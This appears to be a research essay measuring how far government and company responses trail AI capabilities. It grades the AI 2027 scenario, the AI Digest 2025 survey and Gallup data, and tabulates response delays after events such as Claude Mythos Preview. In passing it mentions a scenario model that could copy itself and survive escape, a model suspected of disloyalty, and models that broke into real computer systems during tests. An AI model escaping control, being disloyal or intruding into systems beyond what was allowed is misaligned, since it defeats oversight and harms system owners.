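# How far institutional responses trail AI capabilities, and how to allow for the delay in forecasts

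## What is being dated: capabilities, events and responses

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly date capabilities, such as the year in which AI systems will write software as well as the best programmers or break into well-defended computer networks without human help. These dates make up a capability calendar. Some forecasts also date reactions, such as when a government will step in, a legislature will pass a law or the public will take alarm, and these dates make up a response calendar. Anyone planning around AI needs both, because harm can happen between the arrival of a dangerous ability and an effective reaction to it. Many lawyers, officials and AI researchers believe that responses come late. They may well be right, but people who argue about the delay often measure it between different pairs of dates, and the choice of dates can change the result from days to years.

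### One forecast, two calendars

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) dated both. The scenario, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it builds stronger and stronger models. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which might be able to copy itself onto other servers and survive if it escaped. In March it has a superhuman coder, which outperforms the best human programmers and runs in hundreds of thousands of copies. By September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human.

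*AI 2027* also dates the responses by month. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the Department of Defense, and the President adds security requirements to the company's defence contract. Chinese spies steal the model the same month, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. In August the White House tightens chip export restrictions. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo about Agent-4 to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee that runs the company jointly with its executives.

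These gaps are short. About a month separates Agent-2 from the government briefing and Agent-4 from the committee, and the leak and the committee fall in the same month. The speed depends a lot on the instrument, meaning the kind of response: company action, emergency order, executive order, statute, agency rule, enforcement or treaty. A contract amendment needs a few signatures. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that Congress and the courts could not stop OpenBrain because they are "too slow, too divided" and too poorly informed. Rival companies push for immediate regulation in July 2027, but they are too late. The writers call much of the scenario guesswork, and their uncertainty increases substantially after 2026, so the dates are more useful as an example of a double forecast than as evidence about real governments.

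### Late, or later than predicted

People often confuse the claim that responses come after the capability milestone with the claim that they come later than forecasters predicted. Either claim can be true without the other. If a forecaster expects a statute three years after a milestone and the legislature passes it after two and a half, the response trails the capability but comes earlier than predicted. If a forecaster expects a safety rule two years before a milestone and the rule arrives one year before it, the response comes later than predicted but still precedes the capability.

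Some notation keeps the claims apart. Let *C* and *R* be the actual dates of the capability and the response, and *c* and *r* the dates that the forecaster gave. The first claim is that *R* − *C* is positive. The second is that *R* − *r* is positive. Neither of them settles whether institutions were slower to react than the forecaster assumed, which depends on the difference between the actual delay and the predicted one:

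(*R* − *C*) − (*r* − *c*) = (*R* − *r*) − (*C* − *c*)

The error in the predicted delay is the error in the response date minus the error in the capability date. The superhuman coder was forecast for March 2027 and the Oversight Committee for October 2027, seven months later. Suppose the coder appears in March 2028 and a comparable committee in June 2028. The response is then eight months later than predicted and the capability twelve months later, so the actual delay is three months, four fewer than predicted. A critic who graded only the response date would conclude that the government was slow, although it reacted to the capability faster than the forecasters expected.

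### The chain of dates

"The capability" and "the response" can each be dated in several ways. A full sequence has nine events, each with its own date: the ability first exists; the developer notices it; the public learns of it; someone suffers harm; officials start to pay attention; they make a decision; the decision takes legal force; an authority enforces it; and the people or firms it binds comply. The order can vary. Harm sometimes comes before the public learns of the ability, and it may never occur.

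An invented example shows how much the measured delay depends on the choice of start and end. A company trains a model that can break into the control software of water utilities. Staff notice this seven weeks later but do not disclose it. A criminal uses the model to shut down a pumping station, and a newspaper reports the cause. The government issues an emergency order restricting access to the model, and the legislature later passes a law on utility security.

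| Step | Date | Time from public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Ability exists | 1 March 2029 | −101 days |
| Developer notices | 20 April 2029 | −51 days |
| Harm | 2 June 2029 | −8 days |
| Public disclosure | 10 June 2029 | 0 |
| Official attention | 12 June 2029 | 2 days |
| Emergency order: decision and legal force | 17 June 2029 | 7 days |
| Statute: decision | 10 December 2030 | 18 months |
| Statute: legal force | 10 June 2031 | 24 months |
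| Statute: first enforcement | 10 March 2032 | 33 months |
| Statute: most utilities comply | 10 December 2032 | 42 months |

The same event gives different delays depending on which dates are compared. A minister can truthfully say that the government acted within five days of taking up the matter, while a critic can truthfully count three years and nine months from when the capability first exists to when most utilities comply. The delay is 108 days from capability to emergency order, and two years from disclosure to a statute in force.

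### Rules for dating a response

Delays from different events are comparable only if they are measured by the same rules, so each delay here starts at public disclosure. The most important events for this purpose are AI security events, which are dated public occurrences in which an AI system's abilities or behaviour threaten computer systems, the security of the model itself, or national security. Outsiders can usually check when such an event became public, but seldom when the ability first existed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, points out that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. In the *AI 2027* scenario, this gap widens as the fictional company OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, and the public's knowledge of the frontier grows steadily more out of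 date. Starting at disclosure hides any time between a developer's discovery and its announcement, so earlier dates, where known, belong in the record next to the disclosure date.

Each delay figure should also include the instrument and the step it reached, as in "seven days to an emergency order in force" or "eighteen months to a signed statute". An average of these two figures isn't usable because it doesn't describe any actual response.

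Events that brought no response stay in the data. If an event became public fourteen months ago and no statute has followed, the delay for a statute is at least fourteen months. Statisticians call this a censored case. Dropping censored cases would make institutions look faster than they are, because only events that drew a response would remain.

A rule that predates the event has a negative delay. If a security statute for water utilities had been in force since June 2027, the invented event would have a delay of minus two years for that statute. This holds only if the older rule covers the event, and much of the legal argument is about whether it does.

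### The pacing problem

Scholars of technology and law call the general claim that law trails technology the "pacing problem". *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) follows the writer Larry Downes in describing it as the difficulty that incremental laws, which take several years to enact, have in keeping up with innovation. Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* accepts that innovations normally precede the rules for them and that the rules catch up in due course, and it reserves the term for a lag that is inordinate and unreasonable. This narrower usage is better, because it is close to a truism that rules follow inventions. Calling a lag inordinate requires some idea of what lag is ordinary, and that takes comparison cases.

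The lag has been attributed both to rapid technological change and to slow government. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) lists three drivers: new technologies combine with one another and with ever cheaper computing, citizens absorb new tools quickly and expect more, and government has become less able to adapt. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes the third in more detail for American agencies, where administrative lawyers call it ossification. Over the decades, Congress, the courts and the White House have added cost-benefit analyses, environmental assessments and executive review to rulemaking. Agency lawyers draft each rule in anticipation of lawsuits, and many agencies avoid making rules altogether, relying instead on guidance documents and informal enforcement.

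Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. They give the example of rules that single out models for extra scrutiny based on how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, which such a threshold does not count. A rule can therefore pass on schedule and still fail to cover the models it was meant for, because the technology changed during drafting. According to Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, the European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass and will be hard to amend. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes a similar gap for international rules, which take years to develop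 while AI iteration cycles last months or even weeks.

### A slow response does not prove a widening gap

Many writers go straight from saying that models change monthly and laws take years to saying that the gap is growing. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) shows AI capability as an exponential curve and institutional oversight as a straight line beneath it. The diagram is conceptual, and neither line is based on measurements.

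In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write the timing mismatch as τ(capability) < τ(response), meaning that the interval between consequential changes to deployed systems is shorter than the time needed to assess a change and respond adequately. They argue that this inequality does not establish that any gap widens. Existing restrictions may already cover the new system, and a developer can hold back deployment until the response is ready. The size of the changes matters as well as their frequency. Showing that the gap widens would require measuring capability and control on a common scale and finding that capability grows faster, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that no such scale exists. Even a constant gap would not be reassuring, since it may have been unsafe from the start.

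Suppose an important capability change comes every six months and each response takes three years. If institutions can work on many responses at once, the backlog levels off at six changes after the first three years, and each response comes three years after its change. If they can work on only one response at a time, they will have dealt with four of twenty-four changes after twelve years, and the backlog will still be growing. The cycle times are the same in both cases, so comparing them doesn't show whether the backlog will keep growing. That also depends on how many responses institutions can work on at once.

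### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a society can easily steer a technology while it is young, but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. A legislature that could pass a statute in a week would solve the pacing problem but still face the dilemma, because it would be acting when it knew least about the technology's harms.

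Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem in AI as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A shorter delay is therefore not always better. Institutions spend some of the time between disclosure and decision finding out what happened, and an order issued within days may rest on a wrong account of the event.

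Scholars dispute how binding the dilemma is. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies and questions three assumptions behind it, about time, knowledge and the power of the actors involved. Collingridge also criticized the dilemma and proposed ways of keeping a technology controllable. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* denies that it is a true dilemma. By contrast, the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the tension between knowledge and control is deeper than Collingridge's before-and-after version, and that other scholars have based it on uncertainty instead of sequence. If they are right, waiting may not bring the missing knowledge, and a long delay could achieve very little.

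### Does existing law already cover new systems?

Some lawyers doubt that there is much of a lag to measure. Dickinson argues that general law (compensation for harm, contract, due process, criminal penalties) long predates AI and can already govern it. "Fraud is still fraud", whatever tool the fraudster uses. Dickinson also argues that legal change should be rare, modest and general, because new statutes aimed at one technology tend to protect incumbents, freeze early designs and become outdated. If this is correct, most AI events should have a large negative delay, since the law that covers them came first, and dating the response from the first bill with "artificial intelligence" in its title would create a false lag.

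The argument holds for much of human conduct. A criminal who uses an AI model to break into a company's network commits the same offence as one who does it without one, and the law against it was already in force.

It holds less well when the question is what an old law means for a new situation. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Dickinson presents as a warning against sweeping technology statutes, is an example. Congress passed it in 1986 against hackers of government systems and in 1996 extended it to almost any machine connected to the internet. Courts then disagreed for decades over whether an employee who misused a work computer "exceeds authorized access". The Supreme Court did not settle this basic question about the law's reach until 2021, thirty-five years after the law was passed, when it took up the statute for the first time. In *Van Buren v. United States*, it decided by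 six votes to three that the phrase covers only information a person has no right to obtain. Dickinson blames the drafting, but judges resolved the question through gradual, case-by-case interpretation, the method he recommends, and they took longer than most legislatures do.

Technology-neutral wording does not reliably avoid this problem. Congress tried to write the Copyright Act of 1976 in neutral terms, but home video recorders and later digital streaming still produced disputes that its drafters had not foreseen, as Dickinson himself reports. More recently, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a technology-neutral law that sorted AI systems by use. Large language models, which have no single use, broke into the news at the end of 2022, according to *LLMs Meet the AI Act*. Legislators had to add separate provisions for general-purpose models before the Act entered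 into force in August 2024. The delay is about minus twenty months if measured to the proposal and about plus twenty if measured to entry into force. Only the second figure measures the delay to a text that dealt specifically with the new models.

Liability is still unsettled. Bengio and colleagues accept that tort, criminal and contract law apply to AI companies, but they are uncertain whether these can deal adequately with AI harms. Harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. These general laws also work mostly after someone has been hurt. They give a victim a claim, but do not by themselves oblige a developer to test a model before release or report a near miss.

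It makes sense to count existing law as a response with a negative delay where it plainly covers the event. Where coverage is in doubt, the response dates from the ruling that settles the question, and the case is censored until then. Taking legal force may not be the step that matters most, however. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European specialists in AI policy over two rounds in 2024 and found a consensus that the durability of AI regulation will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its technical details or scope. The panel was small, and industry supplied only two respondents in the first round and one in the second. But it included officials from the European Commission and Parliament, who have reason to know that a law can be in force without being obeyed.

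## Did past forecasts misjudge the capabilities or the responses?

A fair test requires forecasts of both capabilities and responses, made by the same people at the same time, for dates that have now passed. Very few exist. The best documented come from a survey in which several hundred people predicted AI test scores, company revenue and public concern for the end of 2025. *AI 2027* also forecasts both, but most of its dated responses fall in 2027, so nobody can grade them yet.

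### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website of explainers about AI, ran the survey with researchers from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and people could skip any question. Partway through, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best scores on several of the tests, so later respondents knew more than earlier ones.

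Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with what happened. Most respondents came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The respondents were far from typical of the public, which matters when they forecast how soon the public will start to worry about AI.

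The table's last column divides the actual change by the change the median respondent forecast. A figure of 100% means the forecast was exact, and a higher figure means respondents expected too little change.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
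| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 15% |

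The forecasts of test scores were mostly good, and two were almost exact. Respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified by seven points and underestimated OSWorld by about thirteen. The OSWorld error looked smaller until a correction raised the final score from 66.3% to 72.6%. The RE-Bench result is the least certain of the five because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Newer models from other companies might have scored higher.

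The clear forecasting failure was on Cybench, the test closest to the security events that institutions have had to react to. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found two likely causes. Some respondents called the test hard without extrapolating the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would invite scrutiny. This second group misjudged the companies' behaviour rather than AI capabilities, expecting them to be more secretive than they were.

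### Company risk ratings

Four questions about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the 2023 document under which the company rates how dangerous its models are, also depended on both the models' abilities and the company's behaviour. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, 65% that it would do the same for model autonomy, and 30% that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. OpenAI made all three changes. It dropped the fourth category, persuasion, from the framework in April 2025, so that question had no answer.

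One event with a 30% forecast coming true is little evidence that respondents were too cautious. Together, the three medians imply an expected total of about one and a half increases and, if the events were independent, a 12% chance of all three. But they were not independent, because a generally better model raises several ratings at once, so even the combined result is only weak evidence that respondents were too cautious.

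A rating partly measures a model and partly reflects a company's decision. Someone at OpenAI has to decide that the evidence is strong enough and accept the safeguards and publicity that follow. If respondents misjudged that decision, OpenAI acted sooner than they expected. Epoch AI suspects that this was a small part of the error. It thinks respondents misjudged capability more, because many did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help with biological weapons.

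### Customers reacted early and the public did not

Revenue is even harder to classify as either a capability or a response, because it depends both on what the models can do and on how quickly people and firms start paying for them. If it counts as a response, the response was much faster than forecast. The median respondent expected annualised revenue (a recent month's sales scaled up to a year) to reach $16 billion, and the actual figure was nearly double that.

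Part of this error came from the survey. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI number from August 2024. The year-end figure would have been about $6.4 billion, and many respondents expected revenue to grow two- to threefold in a year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, still far short of the result, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold. A few people may have confused annualised revenue with the year's total, but of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine clearly used the right measure and only two used the wrong one.

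By contrast, respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. They expected the share of Americans who called technology the country's most important problem to rise about fivefold, but it barely changed. Some forecast a share above 5% because they thought job losses and worries about AI safety would capture public attention during 2025. Epoch AI warns against reading much into the overestimate, since many respondents probably picked a round number such as 1% or 2% without much thought.

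Epoch AI also suggests that respondents did worse on real-world effects because they had less good data to extrapolate from. That may explain the revenue error. It explains the error about public concern less well, because respondents had a nearly flat baseline from a regular poll but expected a break in the trend. A forecast of no change would have missed by a quarter of a percentage point, while the median forecast missed by almost one and a half points.

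A generally slow society would not explain both errors. A forecaster who assumed that every reaction would lag would have predicted public concern well and revenue very badly. People can buy a subscription without the approval of a majority or a committee, and while still worrying about inflation.

### Gallup's monthly measure of concern

Gallup asks about a thousand American adults by telephone what they consider the most important problem facing the country. Respondents answer in their own words and may name more than one problem. *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, a prediction market that copied the survey question, settles on the average of the latest four monthly results as of 31 December 2025 for answers that Gallup files under "advancement of computers/technology".

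On the same measure, Gallup (2026) recorded less than 0.5% from January to March, 1% in April, and less than 0.5% from May to July. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table then shows 1% in August and September. These months include the reaction to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic restricted in April because of its hacking ability. Whatever governments and companies did about that model, the poll results hardly changed.

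Gallup rounds its results to whole percentages and prints an asterisk for anything below 0.5%, so the decimals in the survey result are less precise than they look. Three months with an asterisk and one month at 1% average 0.625% if each asterisk counts as half a point, the most it can stand for. On the same assumption, June to September 2026 averages 0.75%, a difference of one month's rounding. Both figures are too far from the forecast of 2% for rounding to explain the gap, and sampling error is an unlikely explanation with four polls of about a thousand people each. The level that respondents expected by December 2025 had still not been reached nine months later, so the delay counts as a censored case.

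The question can miss concern about AI, because a person may be very worried about AI and still name another problem first. In September 2026, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might say "jobs", which Gallup counts separately and which also stood at 1%. The poll measures whether people rank AI above other problems, and the public can support regulation long before that happens. It is still the right measure for grading these forecasts, because the forecasters chose it.

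*AI 2027* uses a similar measure. In its scenario, 20% of Americans name AI as the most important problem in October 2027, after the leak about Agent-4. Gallup's technology category would have to rise from 1% to 20% in thirteen months to match this. Gallup's series can move that fast. Mentions of economic problems rose from 22% in October 2007 to 77% in November 2008, but that took a financial crisis that people could see in their savings and house prices.

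Other forecasters also expect a sharp rise, though a smaller one than before. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site about the Gallup result for January 2028, had a forecast of 19.3% from 136 forecasters in August 2025 and 11.7% from 96 forecasters in July 2026. The two groups evidently differ, so the fall may not measure how far individuals changed their minds. Even the lower forecast is more than ten times Gallup's highest monthly figure for 2026 up to September, which was 1%.

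### The responses that *AI 2027* dated

On 5 December 2026 most of the scenario's dates for reactions by governments and companies still lie ahead.

| Date in the scenario | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China begins to nationalise AI research and pool its computing power | Due; no clear sign of it by August 2026 |
| Mid-2026 | The leading American company can protect its models against top cybercrime groups and disloyal staff | Due; doubtful |
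| Late 2026 | The Department of Defense contracts directly with the leading company | Due; happened in 2025 |
| Late 2026 | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Due by 31 December |
| February 2027 | Officials receive a briefing on Agent-2; after its theft, military and intelligence staff join the company's security team | Not yet due |
| May 2027 | The defence contract requires security clearances for everyone working on the models | Not yet due |
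| July 2027 | The company's net approval falls to −35% | Not yet due |
| August 2027 | The White House tightens chip export rules and plans for a possible seizure of rival companies' data centres | Not yet due |
| October 2027 | Congress issues subpoenas, a joint Oversight Committee begins work, and foreign leaders demand a pause | Not yet due |

The contracting forecast was more than a year too late. The scenario dated the start of such work to late 2026, but the Department of Defense announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million in June 2025, two months after the scenario appeared. The agreement used the type of contract that Kokotajlo and colleagues had guessed in a footnote, one that avoids much of the normal purchasing process.

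The two forecasts for mid-2026 were less accurate. The scenario's writers concluded in August that China had probably not consolidated its AI projects, though they said they are not experts on China. They also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the predicted level of security, which includes protection against insiders. Both companies now run AI agents inside their own systems, and it is unclear whether these agents count as insiders. If the standard covers only the theft of trained models, the security forecast looks more accurate.

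Grading several of the later items by date alone is misleading because they depend on a trigger. The White House sends in security staff in February 2027 only because Agent-2 is stolen. If nobody steals a comparable model, no such order will follow, and a grader who looks only at the date will record a missed response even though there was no theft to respond to. The more useful forecast is that the government will send in staff less than a month after a theft, which only a real theft can test.

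The same applies to public alarm. The 20% figure for October 2027 follows a leak to a newspaper that reveals a secret model, its suspected disloyalty and its ability to help make biological weapons. If no such leak happens, a low Gallup figure that month would show that the forecast was wrong about the leak, but not necessarily about how Americans would react to one.

### What the overall grades measure

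AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) also grades the group's scenario as a whole. It gives each numerical prediction a pace multiplier, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved at half the speed. The main result was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and most of the descriptive predictions were on pace.

This figure depends heavily on how the items are grouped. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concern computing power. To keep these from dominating, the graders averaged within categories first and then across them, which gave results between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace. Weighting all fifteen predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

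Individual results vary even more. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted for the leading company. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

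These results cover capabilities, money and computing power. Almost none of the responses in the scenario were due by the end of 2025, so the 65% doesn't show whether governments or the public were slow. Nor can it be combined with the flat Gallup series to show that responses trail even slower-than-forecast capabilities, because a pace multiplier for fifteen mostly technical numbers and a poll result have no common scale.

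By August 2026 the group put progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace and used 75% as a working figure. It now also graded its forecast of public salience, or how prominent AI is in people's minds, and called this its biggest error. The group wondered whether it had chosen a bad measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier even though the poll had not moved. That may be right, but changing a measure only after a miss makes the next forecast easier to defend, so forecasters should record a second measure before they know its result.

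### The capability verdict changed within months

In November 2026 the same forecasters sharply revised their view of when AI capabilities would arrive. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of the scenario.

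Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. All the writers now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They define this as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They wrote the post quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

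This reversal affects whether the response comes before or after the capability. In the scenario, the superhuman AI researcher appears in September 2027, 29 months after publication, and the Oversight Committee follows a month later. At 65% of the predicted pace, the AI researcher would take about 45 months and arrive in December 2028. A committee formed on its forecast date would then come fourteen months before the AI researcher. Under the November forecasts, it would come at about the same time as the AI researcher or later.

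Between these two calculations, the revised capability date alone turns the committee's response from early to late. Anyone who concluded in February 2026 that forecasters had overestimated capabilities and should allow more time for responses would have had to withdraw the first claim by November.

### A tracker that finds risks early

An independent tracker follows 53 predictions from the scenario. Its keeper reports that most capability predictions are behind schedule, while those about safety, security and governance are on time or early. If this is right, it contradicts the idea that it is the responses that arrive late.

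The leading example is Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws without human guidance. The tracker treats this as an early arrival of the hacking ability that Agent-2 has in early 2027. Finding software flaws is a capability, but the tracker files it under security, which makes the security column look early. A reader who takes "security and governance" to mean "responses" will wrongly conclude that responses came early. In fact, a dangerous ability came sooner than the scenario's date for it, which leaves institutions less time to respond. Hacking, as measured by Cybench, was also the ability that respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated most.

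Kokotajlo and colleagues did better than those respondents on this point. They expected a Cybench score of 85% in early 2026, and the best score at the end of 2025 was already 82%. Hacking capabilities were therefore close to their scenario's forecast, although progress on software engineering tests was slower than it predicted.

The tracker's own totals give the pattern little support:

| Status | Predictions |
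|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

Only three predictions are ahead and four behind, so a claim that one kind runs early and another late rests on at most seven predictions. Reclassifying two of them could remove the pattern. The success rate also depends on which predictions are counted. Those that are confirmed, ahead or on track make up 27 of all 53 predictions (51%), but 27 of 31 (87%) without the 22 that are emerging or not yet testable.

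Each step involves judgement. The keeper decides which sentences of the scenario count as separate predictions, AI agents collect the evidence, and the keeper approves every change of status by hand. A label such as "on track" is itself a forecast, because the outcome is not yet known. The tracker includes the reasons and counterevidence for each item, so others can check the labels. Nobody has yet published a version in which several people grade the same items independently, which would show how much of the pattern depends on the grader.

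It would be cleaner to use the report card only for reactions and to group them by who has to react. In the items graded above, the Department of Defense signed a contract early and customers paid early. The Chinese government had not consolidated its AI companies by the forecast date, and the American public had not put AI anywhere near the top of its priorities. Those who moved early could act alone and stood to gain immediately. This is a plausible explanation, but four cases chosen after the fact cannot establish it.

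### How much such a small sample can support

The people behind these sources also overlap. Members of AI Futures Project wrote the scenario, helped run the survey and graded their own predictions. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, chose the survey's scoring method and decided how its questions were settled, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. Epoch AI wrote its analysis in collaboration with the group. A shared assumption, such as that the public is about to take notice of AI, can therefore appear in every source and look like independent confirmation. The overlap doesn't suggest that the results are wrong, since anyone can look up test scores and Gallup figures.

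Some evidence suggests that better forecasters are less prone to this habit. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, its staff did particularly well in the 2025 survey on Cybench and on public concern, which they expected to rise more slowly than the median respondent did. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Larsen and Kokotajlo also helped write the scenario that gives the 20% figure for October 2027. They seem to expect little change in a normal year and a sudden jump after a dramatic event, a coherent view that a one-year survey cannot test.

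Beliefs about the speed of AI progress made less difference. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later, so the survey gives no reason to think that people with short capability timelines are worse at forecasting other things.

The survey's next round closed on 25 January 2026, with questions on test scores, revenue, public opinion and AI's effect on research speed. It covers the whole of 2026, so final results are not yet available. At least one individual forecast for the year has already underestimated AI capabilities. *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a mid-year review of ten predictions, reports that its writer had been 80% confident that AI would not play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old by December. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps, and Anthropic's Fable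 model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours.

The most serious gap is that none of these forecasts gives a date for a specific AI safety statute, an agency rule or its first enforcement, which are what people usually mean when they say that law trails technology. The survey covered a company's risk ratings, sales and a poll. The scenario's dated responses are mostly acts of the executive branch and the leading company, plus some subpoenas and protests. The graded record can support a modest correction to forecasts of public alarm, which people who follow AI closely tend to expect too soon, but it can't support one for legislation.

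One well-known forecast of a government response remains open. In the June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the United States government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) by 2027 or 2028. The phrase "some form of" will make the forecast hard to grade, because a generous reader would accept a defence contract and a strict one would accept only a programme under government control. Someone needs to choose between these readings before the end of 2028, preferably before it is clear which of them would make the forecast come true.

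## How institutions reacted to AI events and milestones, 2022 to 2026

The graded forecasts don't cover statutes, agency rules or enforcement, so evidence about those has to come from what governments and companies did. Five events serve as starting dates for measuring the delays. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards for general use. On 28 July it published a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

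Each delay in the table runs from the day the event became public, following the dating rules set out earlier. "At least" marks a censored case.

| Instrument | Event | Response and the step it reached | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company action | Mythos | Anthropic limits access to about 50 partners | 7 April 2026 | 0 days |
| Company action | HAWK | Designers withdraw the scheme | 29 July 2026 | 1 day |
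| Company action | Mythos | Mozilla ships 271 fixes for Firefox | 21 April 2026 | 14 days |
| Company action | Test break-ins | Six companies sign voluntary commitments | 30 September 2026 | 62 days |
| Company action | Test break-ins | Anthropic announces that it has cut its internal tests off from the internet | 9 October 2026 | 71 days |
| Emergency order | Fable 5 | Export directive takes force | 12 June 2026 | 3 days |
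| Executive order | Mythos | President signs the order | 2 June 2026 | 56 days |
| Executive order | Mythos | White House issues a security memorandum | 5 June 2026 | 59 days |
| Agency action short of a rule | Mythos | Clearinghouse for software flaws launches | 14 July 2026 | 98 days |
| Agency action short of a rule | Mythos | Voluntary testing framework complete, according to an official | 1 August 2026 | 116 days |
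| Agency rule | Mythos | Cyber defence directives for federal agencies | Still awaited on 29 July 2026 | At least 113 days |
| Enforcement | Test break-ins | European Commission investigation | Still only planned on 4 December 2026 | At least 127 days |
| Statute | Mythos | Federal law on frontier AI | None by 30 September 2026 | At least 176 days |
| Statute | ChatGPT | EU AI Act in force | 1 August 2024 | 20 months |
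| Statute | ChatGPT | California's SB 53 in force | 1 January 2026 | 37 months |
| Statute | ChatGPT | EU AI Act enforceable against general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 44 months |
| Statute | ChatGPT | New York and Illinois laws in force | Due 1 January 2027 | 49 months |

### From the Mythos announcement to an executive order

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and the restrictions on it together. It reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It therefore gave access only to selected organisations, which would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. This programme, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 partners, and *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the company expanded it in June. The delay of zero days does not include the time between Anthropic's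 discovery of these abilities and its announcement.

Federal officials also reacted within weeks, but they did not issue a rule. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an urgent meeting that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and then Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell held with the heads of large financial firms. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Technology companies and other White House officials resisted the idea.

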